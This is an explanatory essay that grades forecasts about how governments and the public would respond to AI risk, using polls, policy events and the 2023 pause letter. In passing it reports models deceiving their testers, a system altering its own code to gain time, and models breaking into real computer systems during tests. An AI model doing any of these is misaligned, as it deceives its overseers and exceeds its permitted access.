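# Expectations about how institutions and governments would respond to AI risk, compared with events from 2023 to 2026

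## What was predicted, and how a policy prediction is scored

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Most arguments about it concern how fast the technology will advance and how hard it will be to make safe. Another is about whether governments, companies, courts and voters would notice a real danger in time and do anything useful about it.

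Pessimists expected institutions to neglect AI risk or respond too late, and optimists expected them to respond adequately. A person can think AI extremely dangerous and still be an optimist in this sense, because the terms describe expectations about institutions rather than the technology. For years neither camp had much evidence. The four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 brought open letters, summits, executive orders, testing institutes, lawsuits and new laws. Many of these concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

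Comparing those events with the predictions is harder than it sounds, because almost nobody wrote a prediction that could clearly turn out wrong. Most of the well-known texts are arguments in which the forecast is hard to find.

### The fire alarm

The pessimists' best-known text is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, from October 2017. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the danger from smarter-than-human AI. The essay starts with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even once they were coughing. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, and those sitting with two actors who feigned calm responded 10% of the time. The usual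 explanation is that people don't want to look panicky, so they act calm while checking the others, who are also acting calm.

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm gets people out of a building by making it socially safe to leave. The alarm is rather weak evidence of fire, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, which philosophers call common knowledge, so no one loses face by walking out.

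Yudkowsky argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human breadth of ability, would give no such signal. Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he helped build the first working aeroplane. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. People can also explain away any milestone short of AGI. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, the main lesson was that chess needed less general intelligence than people had thought. Leading researchers had published their own criteria for alarm, but all of these would be met too late. As Yudkowsky read them, the researchers would be alarmed when they could see how to build AGI with current tools, no longer found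 their own work difficult, or met an AI that already seemed smart in conversation.

He predicted that AGI would arrive with "no unmistakable sign before then that everyone knows and agrees on". Under what he called the law of continued failure, an institution that is failing massively and obviously will not suddenly become competent after the next shock, because an institution able to learn from the shock would mostly have avoided the failure. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) highlighted the essay's closing lines, in which people who wait for certainty do not act "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

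The essay is about agreement on how near AGI is. It does not predict that parliaments will pass no AI laws, although later readers often treat it that way. Yudkowsky even allowed for a general social panic, which he said would arise by coincidence, rest on terrible reasoning and focus on relatively trivial dangers. This makes him hard to grade, because if public alarm appears, a defender can call it coincidental.

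Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, replied four years later. Grace (2021) tentatively accepted that fear of embarrassment makes people underreact to danger when others are present, but doubted the part about alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a person surrounded by calm actors stayed even though a fire alarm was also ringing. People ignore alarms in airports, hospitals and subway stations. She suspected that when people do leave, it is often because someone in authority will be annoyed if they stay, or because the noise is unbearable.

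Grace's alternative was that concern ratchets up, though more slowly than it should, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking silly first. She sketched several cases in which societies grew cautious with no single alarm. Small groups were already investigating the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences backed the ozone-depletion hypothesis in 1976 and countries began to ban CFCs. Worry about recombinant DNA spread from a handful of scientists to the Asilomar conference, against opposition that lasted to the end. Grace said that some of this came from a quick look at Wikipedia. The sample also misses any danger that everybody ignored, because it would have left no history of mounting concern to find. She conceded that the process does not look obviously up to the challenge.

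If Yudkowsky is right, the uncertainty of 2017 would persist until very near the end, whereas Grace's view implies that concern would rise in uneven steps and that a famous scientist changing sides would matter about as much as a new AI system.

By their own account, the pessimists were partly wrong in the first large test of their predictions. In January 2024 MIRI (2024) reported that the public and policymakers had been more receptive to arguments about extinction than it had expected. Its chief executive had attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI moved its main effort from research to policy and communication, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the organisation as relatively more hopeful about international agreements to stop frontier development. Policy work still seemed to MIRI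 "very unlikely to save us", though less unlikely than the other plans.

### The claim that the warnings had already come

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that might move people and governments to act. Many people who accepted that no alarm would sound still hoped for a warning shot. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argued that several warnings had already passed. *The Lemoine Effect*, part of that supplement, lists Microsoft's Bing chatbot writing about engineered viruses and stolen nuclear codes, models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceiving the researchers who tested them, and a system from Sakana AI trying to change its own code to get more time for a task. "The world has done nothing in response," they wrote.

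Their explanation takes its name from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. The most easily alarmed person is the first to raise each alarm and raises it too early, so others correctly dismiss it. People then treat the subject as stale, even once the technology has advanced enough to justify the worry.

They allowed that a shock could be useful. But *Will there be warning shots?*, from the same supplement, points to Covid as a shock that did not lead to a ban. On paper it was the perfect occasion to ban the riskiest virus research, yet that research continued largely unfettered. As a contrasting example, they cited the United States' response to the September 11 attacks. It toppled a largely unrelated government in Iraq because officials who already wanted to do so now had an excuse. A minor AI disaster could lead to a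 ban on superintelligence in the same way if people in government were ready to use it.

The claim about ignored warnings has stronger and weaker versions. The strongest uses the word "nothing", which is hard to reconcile with MIRI's own story of senators taking notes in 2023, though no one can show that those senators were reacting to a chatbot's misbehaviour. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, also in the supplement, makes the milder claim that governments had yet to muster "anything approaching a serious response" as of August 2025. That version is easier to defend but harder to test. Yudkowsky and Soares also admitted that the incidents were small and the AIs involved not dangerous. Indifference to a harmless laboratory result is weak evidence about how people will respond when somebody gets hurt.

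### Barnett's inattentive humanity

The clearest optimist text, Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, appeared on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Barnett (2023) argued against "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", which he found in many stories about the future, including a forecast by Marius Hobbhahn in which AI disasters drop out of the news within days. He pointed to what had happened in a single year, while AI was still fairly harmless: the executive order, a British summit on AI safety, a statement on extinction signed by leading scientists, congressional hearings, and an open letter calling for a pause.

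Barnett also suggested that the assumption came from picturing AGI as Yudkowsky had in a 2011 debate, emerging from a small team with a "brain in a box in a basement". In that scenario, society would have nothing to regulate until the last weeks. But capable systems have reached the market year after year, so people can watch them, get worried and write rules. Barnett added that people often think ahead and listen to experts, and that they naturally care about not being killed by AI.

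Unlike most writers on either side, he put a number on his prediction, giving a 60–90% probability that the United States would adopt AI safety regulations before 2035 that include sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. His examples included testing a model in a simulation, questioning it after altering its weights, and checking its answers with a separate lie detector. Conditional on transformative AI arriving before 2035, he raised the range to 75–94%.

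The essay is less optimistic than its reputation suggests. Barnett worried that legislators would act hastily and badly, as he thought the US Congress had in 1998 when it passed a copyright law that made it illegal to bypass digital locks even where no one infringed a copyright. Readers objected at the time that people worried about extinction had put enormous effort into bringing about the events of 2023. One of them warned that a Republican president might reverse much of the executive order. Barnett held to his view in later posts, writing in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that the default social response to AI "will likely be strong".

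Other optimists made less precise claims. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Google's chief executive as arguing that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more trust in ordinary institutions and less in special measures.

### Grading a prediction step by step

Scoring a policy prediction starts with fixing its wording, date and criteria before looking at the outcome. Barnett's forecast was careful but still left some terms open. He wrote "in the United States", which might or might not include a law in one state, and "sensible", which somebody has to judge. To his credit, he also posted the question on Manifold, a prediction market, with conditions attached. Yudkowsky's claim needs more rewording because its only deadline is the arrival of AGI. A checkable substitute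 might be "By December 2026, no AI event will have led the world's main governments to state jointly that AGI is near and that action is due." This is narrower than what he meant, and the grade should come with a note saying so.

People use the word "response" for four things that should be kept separate. Attention means that the public, the press and officials discuss the risk. Action means that someone with authority does something, such as passing a law or funding a testing body. Adequacy means that the action would reduce the danger, and timeliness means that it arrives before the danger does. In its 2024 update, MIRI reported being pleasantly surprised by the attention but hardly at all by the adequacy, so optimists and pessimists could both cite it. Timeliness is hard to judge because no one knows the deadline. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that a government that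 starts building capacity only when the risks are unmistakable has probably missed its chance for a proportionate response. If they are right, even a law that would otherwise be adequate can come too late.

Scoring a prediction also requires a base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen anyway. A forecast that a summit will end in a declaration deserves little credit, because summits nearly always do. For AI policy, it is hard to choose which past events to use for comparison. Grace's ozone and DNA cases suggest that societies do respond to ambiguous dangers, while the Covid example from Yudkowsky and Soares suggests that they can fail to respond to an obvious one. Both lists are short, and people arguing for a position chose them, so a base rate drawn from either should be treated as rough.

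After that the grade can follow, on a scale of four verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | The checkable version came true in full, by its date |
| Partly borne out | Events went in the predicted direction, but at least one stated condition failed |
| Not borne out | The date passed without the event, or events went the other way |
| Undecided | The date has not come, or the evidence does not settle the criteria |

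A verdict applies only to the checkable version of a prediction. It does not show whether the forecaster was wise, whether the policy was good, or why a forecast failed. Some forecasts fail because people heard them and acted in response, which is known as a self-defeating prophecy.

Finally, the grader should report which other reasonable readings would have changed the verdict, and what the verdict would have been under each. This is tempting to leave out because it makes the result look weaker.

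### What a 75% forecast earns

Verdicts suit predictions stated in words, but the Brier score, proposed by the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950, is better for predictions stated as probabilities. It is the squared error, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

A forecast of 75%, the middle of Barnett's range, scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 if the United States adopts the rules in time and (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625, nine times as much, if it does not.

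| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Squaring the error rewards forecasters for stating the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of the event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². The slope with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 75%, stating 75% gives an expected score of 0.1875, while stating 90% gives 0.21.

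The table also shows why a range is hard to score. If the rules never come, Barnett's 60–90% scores anywhere from 0.36 to 0.81, depending on which end of the range a critic picks. One result is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since someone who says 75% should be wrong one time in four. Scores become informative over dozens of forecasts, or when compared with a rival forecast on the same question. If comparable rules had arrived in 30% of past cases (an invented figure), a forecaster who quoted that base rate would score 0.49 if the event happened and 0.09 if it did not. Barnett's midpoint of 75% would score much better in the first case and much worse in the second.

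### Three meanings of "substantial"

Barnett also wrote that substantial AI regulation would likely occur by default. He gave no number or date, so grading the prediction requires choosing a date. The date used here is December 2026, a little over three years after the essay, and the grading covers only the United States.

On the weakest meaning, "substantial" requires only that binding rules on AI exist somewhere in the country. By that standard, the prediction was borne out, because states had regulated AI so extensively that the White House issued an order in December 2025 seeking to override their rules, according to the Hoover Institution's review of federal policy.

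Under a stricter meaning, that the federal government requires developers to submit frontier models for testing before release, the prediction was not borne out on paper. The same review reports that the Trump administration replaced Biden's approach with a "light touch" in January 2025. In June 2026 the administration created a voluntary framework for sharing models with federal evaluators, through an order whose terms rule out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. In August 2026, *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) still argued that the country needed mandatory vetting.

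What the government does in practice may differ from its written rules. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, the June order set up de facto licensing. It says the administration had revoked public access to Fable, an Anthropic model, over security fears, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be going only to a small set of US companies at the government's request. If so, the verdict rises to "partly borne out", because the government is compelling developers even though no published rule sets out what they must do. If the prediction's date is moved to 2035, the verdict becomes "undecided".

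In its strongest sense, suggested by Barnett's opening paragraph, the prediction is that society will give AI "something approaching both the attention and diligence it deserves". Grading that requires knowing how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks only a worldwide halt would suffice will say the prediction was not borne out, while someone who expects ordinary engineering to solve safety problems may call the existing rules a fair start. Any verdict other than "undecided" would therefore take a side on how dangerous AI is.

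The words "by default" make the forecast hard to score under all three meanings. If they mean "without a push from people worried about extinction", the forecast can't be tested directly, because those people did push. One reader of the essay suggested looking at China, where such people had less influence but the government still introduced rules on deepfakes, recommendation algorithms and generative AI in 2022 and 2023. That supports Barnett's view of governments' appetite for regulation, but it gives less support to his view of what the regulation would contain, since the Chinese tests did not focus on catastrophic risks.

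### How much a partial is worth

A scorekeeper has the most room to be generous when a prediction was partly right. The effect is rarely visible, but the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes roughly ten predictions each year for the next twelve months and publicly grades the previous batch. It has graded 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if each partial counts as half a hit, and 67% if partials count as full hits.

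The gap was wider for the forecasts made in 2025. With two hits, five partials and three misses, they score 20% if a partial counts as a miss and 45% if it counts as half a hit.

One of those partial grades went to the forecast that local opposition to data centers would take the country by storm and sway certain elections in 2026. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* explains that the grade was partial because the November results were not in at publication. On the scale above, the half about elections would have been undecided rather than half right. The same page counts as a hit the forecast of limited progress on global governance beyond voluntary commitments. That forecast came true, but it was close to a prediction that nothing much would happen, and the State of AI Report itself warns that such predictions score well and are uninformative.

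The forecasters graded their own predictions, and they advise readers to be suspicious of those marked partially correct. With half credit for these, their forecasts made up to 2024 scored 67% on policy and 38% on geopolitics. Those figures rest on six policy forecasts and four geopolitical ones, so changing one verdict would move either figure by at least several points. Their finding that the misses had more to do with timing than direction is more useful. In 2018 they expected access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms to become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year, but this didn't happen until about 2022.

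### Where scorekeepers go wrong

Hindsight is the most familiar source of error in scoring predictions. As Yudkowsky's essay points out, people who read history know which signs turned out to matter, but the people who lived through it had no way to tell. For example, the reversal of Biden's executive order looked inevitable once a new administration had dropped it, but in November 2023 it was only one item on a reader's list of things that might go wrong. The remedy is to grade predictions from what people wrote at the time, including the probabilities they gave to outcomes that never happened.

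It is easy to quote a prediction selectively without noticing. A critic could quote "So there isn't going to be a fire alarm. Period" from Yudkowsky's 2017 essay and leave out "It could happen!", which he wrote further down about the chance that some future development would change the picture. A critic could also quote Barnett's 60–90% without his fears about bad lawmaking. Careful critics make mistakes too. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critique of Yudkowsky's forecasting record, has a later note acknowledging that readers had pointed out a more favourable way to understand one of the examples, and that it might be best to leave that example out.

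Forecasts with vague deadlines, such as "too late" or "very near the end", are hard to prove wrong because they give no date. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote a story that ran year by year to 2026, which made it easier to check than an essay. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he could check much of it against events. He had put the fight over chip restrictions in 2024, two years late, and had expected far more AI propaganda than he could see. He could not score his predictions about chip production, which he said were "insufficiently quantitative to really judge how wrong or right they were".

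Forecasts that have not come due can only be judged provisionally. Barnett's runs to the end of 2034, so the federal record so far cannot prove it wrong, though it may lower the odds that an observer would give it today.

### What experts expected in 2026

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, ran a newer survey of expectations between 30 April and 16 June 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. More than 80% of respondents expected international AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035. On a scale where 100 means common rules with enforcement, the median answer was 29. Only 5% thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would be keeping pace with AI.

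Most of these respondents are pessimists in the sense used here. CFR recruited them from its own members and partner institutes, and it does not present them as a representative sample. About 84% were based in North America, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older. They were more likely to rate themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations (73%) than with AI (39%).

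In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal summarise the result as near agreement that governments "are failing to keep pace", but the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked how well institutions will have kept pace by 2035. The 5% is therefore a forecast with nine years to run, and it doesn't directly measure the record up to 2026.

The summary also says that more than 70% of respondents saw a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change, but respondents rated only how far each of seven events would shift their estimates if it happened within three years. More than 70% said an accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9% expected it to have minimal effect. This is a conditional forecast, and it contradicts that of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expected a shock to bring no response, a late one or a misguided one.

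## Public concern about AI

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn published *The next decades might be wild*, a story that Barnett later used as an example of humanity not paying attention. In the story's version of the 2030s, AI models hack computers, message strangers for unclear reasons and cause billions of dollars of damage. The public forgets each case as quickly as "an oil spill in the 2010s or a crypto scam in 2022". When someone uses a stolen pharmaceutical model to make a pathogen that kills about 1,000 people, the media are covering other stories within a week, and no major law follows.

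In Hobbhahn's scenario, lawmakers in the 2020s neglect the long-term danger because voters "don't care and have other pressing concerns related to AI". In the 2030s, the public demands AI regulation, much as it demanded bank regulation after 2008, and governments pass laws that achieve almost nothing. Hobbhahn said he was not confident in the details. In April 2023 he added a note saying that his timelines were too long and that many of the events he had placed in the 2030s would probably come sooner.

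Stefan Schubert replied that people would react much more strongly to such incidents than to an oil spill. Everyone understands oil spills, so a spill makes people angry but doesn't make them expect a wave of others. Harm from a new, poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would make them worry about what came next. Schubert had argued earlier, in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, that forecasters underestimate how far people will act to avoid a disaster they can see coming. One reader offered the First World War as a counterexample, because diplomats had more than a month to settle the crisis and failed.

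### What the polls measure

Hobbhahn and Schubert could each find a poll to support their view, because pollsters use "concern" to mean general worry about AI, belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, support for regulation or a slowdown, or salience, which is how AI ranks against other issues when people vote. Politicians have the most reason to act on salience, because a voter who expects AI to cause extinction and wants strict rules can still choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

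Answers about general worry depend on the options people get and on whether the question is about society or their own lives. Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 37% were equally concerned and excited. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October reported only two answers, and 57% called AI bad for society while 42% called it good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens in the spring, 46% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, but only 28% expected a negative effect on their own lives.

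Poll results on catastrophe vary much more. In September 2026, 73% of Americans said in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Three months earlier, only 27% of registered voters had told another pollster that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Some of that gap may reflect a real change in opinion, but the wording probably explains most of it. "Could potentially threaten" is easy to agree with, and "concerned" can describe either how likely people think an outcome is or how bad they think it would be.

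People also readily agree that many things might end humanity. In a YouGov survey on nine possible causes of extinction, 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 25% for an alien invasion. Some polls add a condition. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, reported that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to do humanity significant harm "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects proper safeguards could agree without being worried.

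Headlines can exaggerate public concern further. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents to a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Landymore (2026) covered a Politico poll that month under a much stronger title, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. In the spring, when YouGov let people choose words for their feelings about AI, 54% picked "cautious" and 23% "scared".

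Most people support regulating AI when the question is general. In the same YouGov survey, 75% wanted AI more regulated. But when YouGov asked about an actual dispute, whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, 40% were opposed, 31% were in favour and 30% were not sure. Support can also rise when a question mentions respected supporters. In April 2023, 69% of Americans backed a six-month pause in some AI development after YouGov told them that a thousand technology leaders had signed a letter asking for one. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development in September 2026, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. The 86% support that Quinnipiac found for independent safety standards is more impressive, because the question mentioned a drawback,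 slower development, though most respondents would not feel it themselves.

Salience is harder to measure, since any question about AI draws attention to AI. Pollsters usually ask people to choose from a list of issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, did this with 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in the poll that produced the 27% figure for extinction. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought extinction likely and chose AI. Most of the 6% must therefore have chosen AI for other reasons. "Don't care" is a little harsh, though, because it includes voters who would rank AI third.

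### The record since 2021

Few pollsters have kept the same wording for long. The table shows the most useful series, plus two similar questions about the pace of AI development from Pew and AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. The pace figures come from Pew Research Center and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The 2024 extinction figure is from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and Quinnipiac's earlier figures are from Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

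| Question | Answer counted | Results | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: how the increased use of AI in daily life makes you feel | More concerned than excited | 2021: 37%; 2022: 38%; 2023: 52%; 2024: 51%; 2025: 50%; June 2026: 52% | 5,023 in 2025; 3,488 in 2026 |
| YouGov: how concerned you are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Very or somewhat concerned | April 2023: 46%; November 2023: 43%; Nov.–Dec. 2024: 36% | 20,810; 1,989; 1,110 |
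| Quinnipiac: what AI will do in people's day-to-day lives | More harm than good | April 2025: 44%; March 2026: 55%; September 2026: 53% | 1,397 in March 2026 |
| Pew, then AP-NORC: the pace of AI development | Too fast | February 2026: 63%; September 2026: 64% | 2,140 in September |

Concern in Pew's series rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread. Hobbhahn had not predicted such a large reaction to a product that had hurt almost nobody. But concern has barely changed since then, even though the technology has kept improving, which doesn't quite fit Schubert's argument.

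Until the end of 2024, the polling on extinction fit Hobbhahn's account better. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) recorded concern at 46% just after the open letter calling for a pause, and at 43% when YouGov repeated the question that November. The drop to 36% in the 2024 poll is too large to be sampling error alone, but that poll was a longer survey, and people may answer a standalone question differently. Concern was higher, at 49%, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, so ignorance does not explain the worry.

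By September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity had recovered, but only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

Whether the parties now appear to disagree about AI also depends on how the survey question is worded. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that in September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called its risks very serious. Grouping "somewhat" with stronger answers hides this difference in intensity. Hobbhahn had expected AI safety to get lost in the culture wars, with each party attaching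 its own causes to it. Labow found that the parties differed over the environment and foreign competition, but large majorities of both wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and other companies later confirmed similar incidents. These incidents were much milder than the disasters in Hobbhahn's story, but they allow a small test of it. Pew Research Center (2026) finished its annual survey on 28 June, so its 52% figure predates the news.

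The general measures show almost no effect from the incidents. Quinnipiac's "more harm than good" figure rose 11 points in the year before them, then went from 55% in March to 53% in September. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was nearly the same in February and September, although the pollsters differed and 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure. These are weak tests, however, because a model breaking into a company's network has little to do with whether AI will harm someone's daily life, and people who already thought AI was moving too fast could not give a stronger answer.

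The extinction question would be a better test, but YouGov's published comparison is with 2023, so the rise among liberals could have come at any time in three years. Industry figures also issued a series of public warnings in September, so any late rise is hard to attribute to the incidents. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described growing worry in Britain after the same warnings. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

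### Data centers on the ballot

Americans' use of AI grew even as many more of them came to expect harm from it. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% had used it to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost every vote except the one in Harwood, North Dakota. Places that hold such a vote have probably already seen a local fight, so the results do not represent the country. Still, a national majority leaned the same way.

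Most of this opposition seems to be about living near a data center. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' reasons. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that 65% opposed a data center in their community in Quinnipiac's March poll, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use. The ABC poll found more opposition to data centers in people's own communities than in the country as a whole, a difference that fear of extinction would not explain.

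Fear of AI does not seem to be driving opposition to local data centers. The best evidence is Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, which found that opposition to a data center in respondents' own area rose 12 points to 61% between March and the summer of 2026, while their expectations of AI and their views on regulating it hardly changed. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* also suggests this. It tested two replies to the claim that America needs data centers to keep up with countries like China, neither of which mentioned catastrophe. A call to build them while protecting consumers and making companies pay their share did 40 points better than a call to slow or stop construction.

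Some people who fear AI itself surely voted for these measures too, if only because their ballot had no other AI question. Candidate races gave them less opportunity to express that fear. In Labow's figures, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party would do a good job. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That opposition could hardly decide many races while voters saw so little difference between the parties on AI.

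### Verdicts on indifference and salience

One testable version of the forecast of indifference is that most Americans would not be worried about AI through December 2026. That did not come true. Majorities called AI bad for society, said it was developing too fast and expected it to do more harm than good. A narrower version, that the public forgets each AI incident within days, remains undecided. Concern was high both before and after the summer's disclosures, so the polls can't show whether people remembered them, and the disasters in Hobbhahn's story were far worse than the incidents disclosed.

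In its checkable form, the prediction about salience was that few Americans would treat AI catastrophe as a leading issue when they voted in 2026. This was borne out, judging by a June poll in which 2% of respondents both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues. That poll predates the incidents, and a similar one from November could change the verdict. If the prediction covers AI in general, it was only partly borne out, because dozens of communities voted on AI data centers, mostly over how living near them would affect residents.

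## The 2023 call for a pause, and whether warnings changed events

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce. The letter also proposed longer-term policies, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated content and liability for harm caused by AI.

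More than 31,000 people signed the letter calling for a pause, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no specific policy proposal. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

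### Six months, forever, or not at all

In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the institute, said he had never expected an immediate pause. He said he mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing a slowdown, because many had kept quiet for fear of looking like Luddites. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay described a similar purpose for fire alarms. But Tegmark said this in September 2023, when everyone knew that no lab had paused, and the letter reads like a sincere request. It cites human cloning and gain-of-function research as work that society had already paused, and argues that society could do the same with AI.

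Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), published in TIME, he estimated that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would track all sales of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and limit the computing power used for training, lowering the limit as algorithms improved. They would also have to be willing to bomb a rogue data center, even at some risk of nuclear war. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how the public would react. One expected the field to lose its credibility because of the article. Another worried that if nothing terrible happened for a few years, people would decide that the doomsayers had overreacted.

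In September 2023, people who already thought AI was dangerous held an online debate about pausing it. According to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), they could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether a pause was possible, or whether it would help.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She wrote that researchers learn to make AI safe by testing ideas on real models, and that a pause would leave them stuck with GPT-4. As evidence, she pointed to the years before 2020, when safety researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and, in her view, achieved very little. She also expected a pause in Western countries to push AI research into secret labs and countries with looser rules.

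Her other main worry was a hardware overhang, a sudden jump in AI abilities when a pause ends and developers can use the better chips made in the meantime. The computing power that a dollar buys had doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/2.5) during a pause of *t* years, which is 16 for ten years, 256 for twenty, but only 1.15 for six months. The overhang is therefore a serious objection to Yudkowsky's plan but a weak one to the institute's, unless a short pause turns into a long one.

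Barnett thought a government might never lift a pause if it demanded proof that advanced AI was safe, because nobody knows how to prove that. He gave a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He cited Germany as a precedent. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany suspended nuclear power for what was meant to be three months, then made the suspension part of a permanent phase-out.

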